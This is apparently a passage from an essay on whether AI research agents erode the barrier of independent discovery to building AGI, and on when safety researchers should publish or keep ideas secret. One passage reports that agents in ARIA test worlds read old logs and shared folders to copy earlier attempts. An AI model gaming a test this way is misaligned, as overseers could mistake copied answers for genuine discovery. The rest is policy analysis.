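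*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that uses questions about 2,344 historical events. If a model can date events from after its cutoff, later texts have leaked into its training data. If it can't, that is evidence against a leak only when the model can date earlier events, since a model that can't date any events would also pass the check.

Another approach is to test ordinary models on very recent discoveries. *Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test in which models try to guess a scientific paper's idea from the list of earlier works it cites. The best single model was right for 13.3% of 643 papers. When several models proposed ideas, reviewed each other's and held a tournament to choose the best, they were right for 36.0%. They were still right for 31.1% of the papers that first appeared after 22 March 2026, which suggests that memory doesn't explain most of their success.

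That is a high rate for guessing the central idea of a paper, but the reference list reveals a lot about that idea. Whoever compiled it already knew the idea and had picked a few dozen relevant works out of millions. A developer looking for an unknown piece has no such list. Even with a 31% chance at each step, the chance of getting ten independent steps right in a row would be about eight in a million.

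Other tests show how much memory might matter. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI agents struggle with research problems from papers published after their training data ends. But as *FIRE-Bench* (2026) points out, the date is only a rough guide to what a model has read, and the newer problems may be harder. Researchers can stop a model from looking up later papers, but *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that they still have no good way to exclude later knowledge stored in the model itself.

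A low success rate may be enough for a developer who can make many attempts. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on problems from published AI papers. The agents were generally unreliable, but one run did better than the original researchers' solution. If each run had a 1 in 35 chance of finding a missing piece, a hundred independent runs would have about a 94% chance of finding it at least once. The developer would still have to pick out the successful run, which is easy when there is a score but can be very hard without one.

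### When is an AI's discovery independent?

Some researchers invent the laws that the AI has to discover, so that it can't remember them from its training text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends artificial worlds with hidden laws. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has run tests of this kind. In early runs, however, the agents could see old logs and shared folders, and some tried to read previous attempts instead of working out the rules. Someone who saw only the final answer might have mistaken it for a discovery.

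Outside a controlled test, it is even harder to be sure that an AI system made a discovery on its own. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people at Anthropic had guided the search more than the company suggested.

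Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If that is correct, the conversations can't have supplied the idea directly. But Anthropic's statement doesn't establish how much its scientists' instructions narrowed the search. Like the groups that found neutrons from fission in 1939, the agents and the Copenhagen team might have made the same discovery separately, since both could start from the same published literature.

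The source of the idea matters to the independent-discovery argument because it affects what another developer could do. If 950 agents can find such a system from a general request, anyone with access to the agents and enough money could make similar discoveries. If experts first told the agents where to look, a developer without those experts would probably have got much less from them.

### Thresholds and access limits

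OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a plan for deciding when a model needs stronger precautions. Jaffe and Sherburn note that all three frameworks include automated AI research as an important capability to track.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 taking a fifth as long as they would have in 2024, for several months. OpenAI committed to strengthening security at "High" and to halting development at "Critical" until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

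Both thresholds concern how much a model speeds up a company that is already excellent at AI research. A model threatens the independent-discovery barrier by helping everyone else, and these two effects can differ greatly. In the table above, an AI at a = 0.9 makes a developer at q = 0.95 two and a half times as likely to build AGI, and a developer at q = 0.5 several hundred thousand times as likely. A model might help OpenAI's own researchers too little to reach a threshold and still do most of the research for a developer that has no researchers.

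A company that owns a strong model can restrict who uses it and for what. If it keeps the best model to itself, the barrier for outsiders returns, and the owner moves further ahead. In the same example, an owner at q = 0.95 with the better AI has a 90% chance of AGI, while an outsider at q = 0.5 with the worse AI has a 0.3% chance.

Selling the model but refusing dangerous requests is harder for AI research than for biological weapons, because a request to make training more efficient looks the same whether it comes from a student, a hospital or a developer trying to build AGI. Some models do refuse such work, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did with one of the eight TasteVal tasks. But other models did that task, and a developer refused by one company can try another.

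Any access limit also stops working once an equally good open-weight model is available. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average. On TasteVal, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a model seven months behind would be about a fifth as efficient as the leader. When the leader is at 2.3 times the expert standard, that model would be at a little under half the standard, and it would pass the experts three to four months later if the trend continued. This calculation assumes that the lag is the same for research as for other abilities, which nobody has shown. Still, it suggests that access limits would delay weak developers by months rather than decades, unless governments also restricted the release of open models.

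Even if AI systems supplied the missing ideas, the cost of computing could keep small developers from building AGI. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods only help at a large scale, a developer with a rented AI and one graphics card could not even tell which of the AI's suggestions were good.

### Ideas that may need long human thought

Some people doubt that AI will supply the decisive ideas. They argue that such ideas come from years of struggle with a problem, and that most researchers never have one. Making a researcher ten times faster at writing code would not produce ten times as many of these ideas. On this view, AI speeds up the work that AI companies already do, which may not be the work that leads to AGI.

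In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the doubt more precise by distinguishing two things AI does well, finding patterns in data and deriving consequences from assumptions, from proposing a new explanation. Einstein had too little data pointing to general relativity to find it as a pattern, and he could not have derived its basic assumptions because everything else followed from them. Zahavy accepts that a language model given those assumptions could plausibly have worked out the rest, but he argues that it could not have come up with the assumptions itself.

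Some evidence supports this. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model data from several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model came up with a different wrong law for each system. But this was a specialised model of orbits, whereas a current research agent can write down equations and test them.

Mathematics provides evidence on the other side. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than just trying every possibility, but he said that, unlike Einstein, it was still combining ideas from the literature. That difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Merton's examples of multiple discovery suggest that many famous human ideas also came when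 the ideas they built on were already available.

Zahavy thinks AI systems might make the jump if they could also simulate the physical world, so his argument is about one type of AI and might not hold for others that developers build later. The claim about years of human struggle is hard to test, because such ideas are rare and nobody knows how many good ones were abandoned because trying them took too much work. If many were, an AI that can test an idea for a few hundred dollars would help even if it never came up with a good one itself.

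Suppose the sceptics are right and AI can find nineteen of the twenty pieces but never the last. A developer with a 1% chance of finding the last piece without the AI's help then has a 1% chance of building AGI, however weak it is at everything else. If someone publishes the last piece, every developer with access to the AI and enough computing power can build AGI. In the earlier example with one very hard piece, publication was that dangerous only if a developer was already excellent at finding the other nineteen.

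## What the argument means for publishing and secrecy

People mostly use the independent-discovery argument when deciding whether to publish an idea that might help build AGI. Safety researchers often face this decision, because anyone who learns how intelligent systems work may also learn how to build better ones. In 2022 John Wentworth, who studies AI safety theory, wrote down the rules he used to make this decision and asked others to criticise them.

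### Relying on obscurity

Wentworth's default was to publish freely, because he thought most researchers get so little attention that their work is effectively private anyway. He estimated that the typical paper gets roughly no citations except from its own author, and that most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it.

He attributed this to a gap between theory and practice. Most ideas that sound good don't work, and the rest usually take months of effort and often further insights. People who build AI systems know this, so they ignore a theory until somebody demonstrates something impressive with it. They also pay attention to famous researchers. Wentworth's rule therefore applies only to little-known people who publish theory without demonstrations and whose work would not improve AI directly.

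The independent-discovery argument also implies that publishing is usually harmless, but for a different reason. Wentworth assumed that readers would lack interest, whereas under this argument they lack ability, so a weak developer would gain nothing from a paper even after studying it for a month.

Wentworth admitted that obscurity may not last, because people may go back and read a researcher's old papers if the researcher later becomes well known. He therefore had a stricter rule for work that would directly improve AI, which was not to publish it and perhaps not to tell anyone. Even a handful of readers might try the idea and produce the demonstration that makes everyone else notice. He expected most such secrecy to last only until the researcher had tested whether the idea mattered.

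He thought the work needed protection from spies only if a spy agency was likely to look and the work could immediately produce a huge improvement. In 2022 he doubted that any spy agency had a first-rate machine learning laboratory. This is less reassuring now, because an agency could pass stolen work to a strong AI company in its own country.

### Pioneers who know what to look for

Steven Byrnes, who thinks a small team might find a much simpler route to AGI, objected that Wentworth was worrying about the wrong readers. Byrnes was concerned about a few pioneers who work on the next big idea long before anyone else takes it seriously, not the many ordinary researchers who follow whatever is popular. He compared the pioneers to someone trying to build the first rocket while everyone else is building faster trains. If the rocket needs better heat-resistant tiles, its inventor will ignore the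 news about trains and search the obscure literature on tiles.

This persuaded Wentworth that obscurity protects much less against pioneers than against most people. There was very little technical work on his subject, so a pioneer looking for it could easily find his. He also expected a pioneer to recognise a useful theory within a few days, without a demonstration.

The objection is strong because one more piece also helps pioneers the most. Suppose an obscure paper discloses one of twenty pieces. Each of 10,000 ordinary developers (q = 0.5) has a 1% chance of noticing it, and a single pioneer (q = 0.95) has a 50% chance. The ordinary developers' chances of building AGI rise by a total of about 0.01 percentage points. The pioneer's chance rises by about 0.9 points on average, roughly a hundred times as much.

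If everybody read the paper, the increases would be about 1 point for the ordinary developers combined and 1.9 points for the pioneer. In this example, obscurity removes nearly all the danger from ordinary developers but only half the danger from the pioneer.

Byrnes's ideal solution was to work out the whole route to AGI, tell nobody, and avoid publishing anything on that route. He conceded that this is hard to do. A researcher who doesn't know the route has to guess which papers a pioneer would want.

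AI systems also make obscurity less useful. One commenter pointed out in 2022 that a future AI could read everything, which busy people can't. Another replied that an AI able to take over the world could come up with the ideas itself. That may be true, but a developer with a specific problem can already use a much weaker AI to search thousands of neglected papers.

### Whether obscure work can be useful

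Another commenter thought that relying on obscurity is self-defeating, because safety research that nobody cares about can't make anyone's AI safer. Safety researchers also need colleagues to build on their work, and many talented people join a field partly for recognition.

The reply was that safety work doesn't have to be famous, because people who think carefully about the problem will know what to look for. But Byrnes's pioneers would find it the same way. Obscurity helps only if people trying to make AI safe and people trying to build AGI search for different things, as they sometimes do. For example, a study of how an AI's goals might change over time would probably interest people working on safety more.

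A third objection was that someone who publishes a series of seemingly harmless ideas might eventually recognise that the next one would complete something dangerous. By then 95% of the work could be public, and a stranger might supply the rest. The twenty-piece model has the same problem.

Wentworth guessed that publishing 95% of the necessary insights would shorten the average time before outsiders used them by perhaps 10%, and publishing all of them by perhaps 20%, provided there was no impressive demonstration. He compared this to a nearly finished software library with no users, where the next programmer who needs it will probably start from scratch. The history of EURISKO fits his guess, since decades of published descriptions led to no known working copy. But if outsiders would otherwise have taken ten years, a reduction of 10% to 20% would still let them finish one or two years earlier.

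*What just happened?* argues that safety researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade, and that their work helped the three leading companies push towards AGI. If this is right, a paper's purpose is a poor guide to whether it is safe to publish. However, the methods that large companies adopted were well known, so this history doesn't refute Wentworth's claim about theory that nobody reads.

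### The call to stop publishing

Tamsin Leake has urged safety researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI and to discuss them only in private with people they trust. Leake argues that almost any insight into AI can help people build it, and that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe. Because safety work needs to finish first, an idea that speeds up both kinds of work can still do harm.

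Leake also rejects the excuse that an idea is already public. People overlook most of what is available to them, so mentioning an old idea again can bring it to the attention of someone who will use it. Leake tentatively thinks that even publicity about AI's dangers does more harm than good, because hearing how powerful AI is can make people want to build it as well as fear it, and a single successful developer could be enough to kill everyone.

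The independent-discovery argument is a poor answer to Leake if it shows only that each disclosure does a little harm, because Leake argues that small effects add up. A thousand posts that each add 0.001 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe together add about one percentage point.

A better answer is that most posts do nothing to advance AI. One researcher replied that it is very hard to think of an idea that substantially improves AI, and even harder to convince anyone else that it works. Developers already have more ideas than they can try, but they don't know which ones are correct. Another participant added that people outside the leading companies tend to overestimate how new their ideas are, because they can't see what the companies already know. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies increasingly keep their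 findings internal, which makes this mistake easier to make.

The argument suggests treating an untested idea differently from evidence that it works. If one idea in a hundred is useful, someone who reads a list of all hundred still has to do a lot of work to find it, unless a convincing experiment has already shown which one to use.

AI is making it cheaper to test research ideas. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at a research task in TasteVal cost $282, so trying each of a hundred ideas once would cost about $28,000 at the same rate. For ideas that show their value in small experiments, an unfiltered list of candidates may soon be nearly as useful as knowing which one works. Ideas that only work at great scale would still cost far more to test.

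### What secrecy costs safety research

Safety researchers learn from each other's work, so one who keeps a result private may be withholding something another needs. Leake accepts that secrecy slows safety research but thinks it slows the people building AI more. It could instead slow safety research more if large companies can do without outside papers and a few scattered safety researchers cannot. A company with hundreds of researchers can discuss an idea internally, but an independent researcher may have nobody to ask whether it is wrong.

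Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit and raise funding, since a researcher who publishes nothing has little to show. It can distort people's judgement as well. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has criticised safety researchers for being too quick to treat ideas as infohazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. He allowed for exceptions, such as a new technique that made training a hundred times faster. But he objected to habitual secrecy because it keeps people from finding out that most of their supposedly dangerous ideas are useless.

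If a shorter wait for AGI leaves less time for safety work, speeding up AI is one way to make it less safe. In that case, it doesn't make sense to go further and say, as some people do, that safety researchers should stop thinking about whether they are speeding up AI and only ask how they can make it safer. Researchers can reasonably ignore the effect if it is tiny, but only after somebody has estimated it.

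A middle position is to keep thinking about a promising idea but wait for someone else to publish it. If the idea really is necessary for AGI, others must eventually find it, and safety researchers can then discuss it openly. An idea's inevitability is as good a reason to wait as to publish now, though people often use it to argue for publishing. It reduces the harm of publishing, because the idea will come out anyway, and the benefit, because safety researchers will get it anyway, but it doesn't show which is larger.

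### Information about what AI can do

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued for publishing tests of existing AI systems, the results, and descriptions of what the systems do well or badly. He would also include small details of how an agent was built if the results made little sense without them.

His main reason was that underestimating AI is dangerous. A company that thinks its model is weak will not protect it properly, and governments are unlikely to act on abilities they don't know about. The people working hardest to advance AI already know the models well, so the information mostly helps everyone else. He estimated that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI, but called this a wild guess.

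Christiano also thought that faster progress on AI agents now would partly slow progress later, because developers would use up the easy improvements sooner. He estimated that speeding up progress by a day now would slow it by half a day later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He thought an extra day for safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, and possibly far more. If it is worth twice as much, the half day that safety research gains later makes up for the day it loses now. The result would be a clear net gain if the later slowdown were 0.9 days and a net loss if there were none.

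His view that details of methods matter little has some support. According to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, within two months of GPT-3's release several people had independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. OpenAI had discussed the idea before training GPT-3. It didn't spread much at first, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because chain of thought didn't yet work very well.

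But GPT-3 is also the best evidence against assuming that sharing information about capabilities does little harm, because publicity about what it could do probably helped later developers more than anything else did. By 2023 companies were already spending billions of dollars on language models, so another test result was much less likely to change their plans. Christiano's case is therefore good for familiar kinds of AI but much weaker for the first evidence that an unfamiliar method works.

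In a 2017 analysis, Nick Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors in the race to advanced AI. A developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on extra safety work without being overtaken. If publications cut that lead to three months, the developer has only three months for the extra work, even if the publications don't help it build AGI sooner.

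### When several people have the same idea

An idea may be published even if nearly everyone who has it wants to keep it secret, because any one of them can publish it. In this situation, known as the unilateralist's curse, the person most likely to publish is whoever most underestimates the danger or cares least about it.

Suppose ten people have a dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish it. If they vote and publish only when at least six agree, the chance falls to about one in 7,000. Someone who wants to publish should therefore find out what others who know the idea think, and doubt their own judgment if most of them have decided not to publish.

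That advice is hard to follow when the ten people have made the discovery separately and don't know about each other. Secrecy is also less useful in that case. If nine other people each have a 10% chance of publishing within a year, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them will, so the tenth person's silence has only a 39% chance of keeping the idea secret. If just one other person has the idea, silence has a 90% chance of keeping it secret for the year.

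A researcher usually has to guess how many others are close to the same discovery. In a discussion prompted by Millidge's essay, people compared two discoveries made at Bell Labs. The inventors of the transistor worried that other laboratories, including one at Purdue University, would get there first. By contrast, Claude Shannon's information theory seems to have surprised almost everyone. Most engineers had assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of channel, so they didn't know there was a general problem to solve.

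A sceptic replied that Shannon was just among the first to meet the problem, because he worked with early computers and encrypted messages, in which one wrong letter could ruin the whole text. Many other engineers, the sceptic argued, would soon have needed a solution. Nobody can rerun history to settle this. Still, when every AI company is working on a problem, rivals are likely to solve it soon after the first company does. Secrecy gains more time for an idea that reveals an overlooked problem, because others might not discover it for years.

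### The encryption discoveries of 2026

Two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, recently had to make a decision of this kind. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

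VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also made progress, though less. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the government asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them paused. Barrett (2026) notes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

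The day before the statement, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser had argued that caution about disclosing discoveries was reasonable but that slowing the research was not. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) warned that nobody could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay within one country or a few laboratories. She disclosed that she had co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point doesn't depend on her impartiality, since at least two companies had found such weaknesses at around the same time.

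Their success is not evidence that many others could do the same. Both companies had some of the best AI models in the world, and it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. But an adversary needs only one capable team, so Goldwasser's warning is serious even if only a few teams are likely to make the discovery.

Adversaries also learn from the statement itself that AI can find weaknesses in widely used encryption, and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't share them. Flerov had to infer from missing papers that others were working on fission, while the companies announced their success. They had a good reason to announce it, because people who run computer systems need to know that they should switch to the new standards. But the companies withheld their methods, so a rival would still have most of the work to do.

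Anthropic withheld results that might endanger existing systems, but on 30 November it published new results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption. Researchers could study these safely because, as Goldwasser explains, the proposed attack would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer to threaten systems now in use.

In such cases, software researchers normally tell the maker of a faulty program privately and publish about 90 days later, by which time the maker should have fixed it. The encryption case is similar, but the fix takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, and much of the internet will probably take longer than that.

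Suppose a hostile team has a 50% chance each year of finding the same weaknesses. Its chance of finding them is about 33% within seven months and 88% within three years. Secrecy therefore protects a system much better if the system changes quickly.

A dangerous idea about AGI has no comparable fix. Nobody can tell AI companies to switch to a safe standard by 2027, because no such standard exists. Secrecy can still gain time, but the people keeping the secret don't know how much they need.

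### Deciding about one idea

Suppose a safety researcher finds a training method that, in small experiments, helps AI learn from projects that take months to succeed or fail. Publishing the method would help people study how a model trained this way might go wrong, but it might also help someone build AGI, because current AI is weak at such projects.

The researcher first asks who lacks the method. The leading companies may have found it and said nothing, so the researcher gives even odds that they don't have it. The researcher then asks who could use it. If it needs enormous training runs, only a few companies could, so most of the paper's thousands of readers would not affect the outcome.

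The researcher then guesses that someone else would publish the method in a year. If the leaders lack it, there is perhaps a 30% chance that its absence is what is delaying them, in which case publishing now would save them the whole year. Otherwise it would save them no time. Publishing now would therefore shorten the time before AGI by an expected 12 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.8 months.

Finally, the researcher estimates what safety work would lose without the paper. Suppose open publication would be worth one extra month of safety research, and sharing the method with a few trusted colleagues would be worth half a month, with a 10% chance that someone leaks it immediately. The choices then compare as follows:

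| Choice | Months lost before AGI | Months of safety work gained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Share with trusted colleagues | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Tell nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Private sharing is best here, but that result depends on invented numbers. If there is a 90% chance that the leaders already have the method, publishing loses only about 0.4 months and becomes the best choice, unless it lets other companies catch up too quickly. An outsider would find it very hard to tell which case applies.

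The decision matters less when someone else would soon make the same discovery. If they would publish in two months instead of twelve, the benefits and drawbacks all shrink to about a sixth, but private sharing is still best.

If the method works on a single gaming graphics card, the table leaves out the main danger. Thousands of developers could use the method, and some would take no precautions. The researcher should then be much more reluctant to publish, even if all the leading companies already know the method.

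The researcher can also share the method privately, spend three months testing whether it works at a larger scale, and then decide whether to publish, since publication can't be undone. On the figures in the table, publishing gains safety work half a month more over the year than private sharing does, so a three-month delay would lose about four days of that gain.
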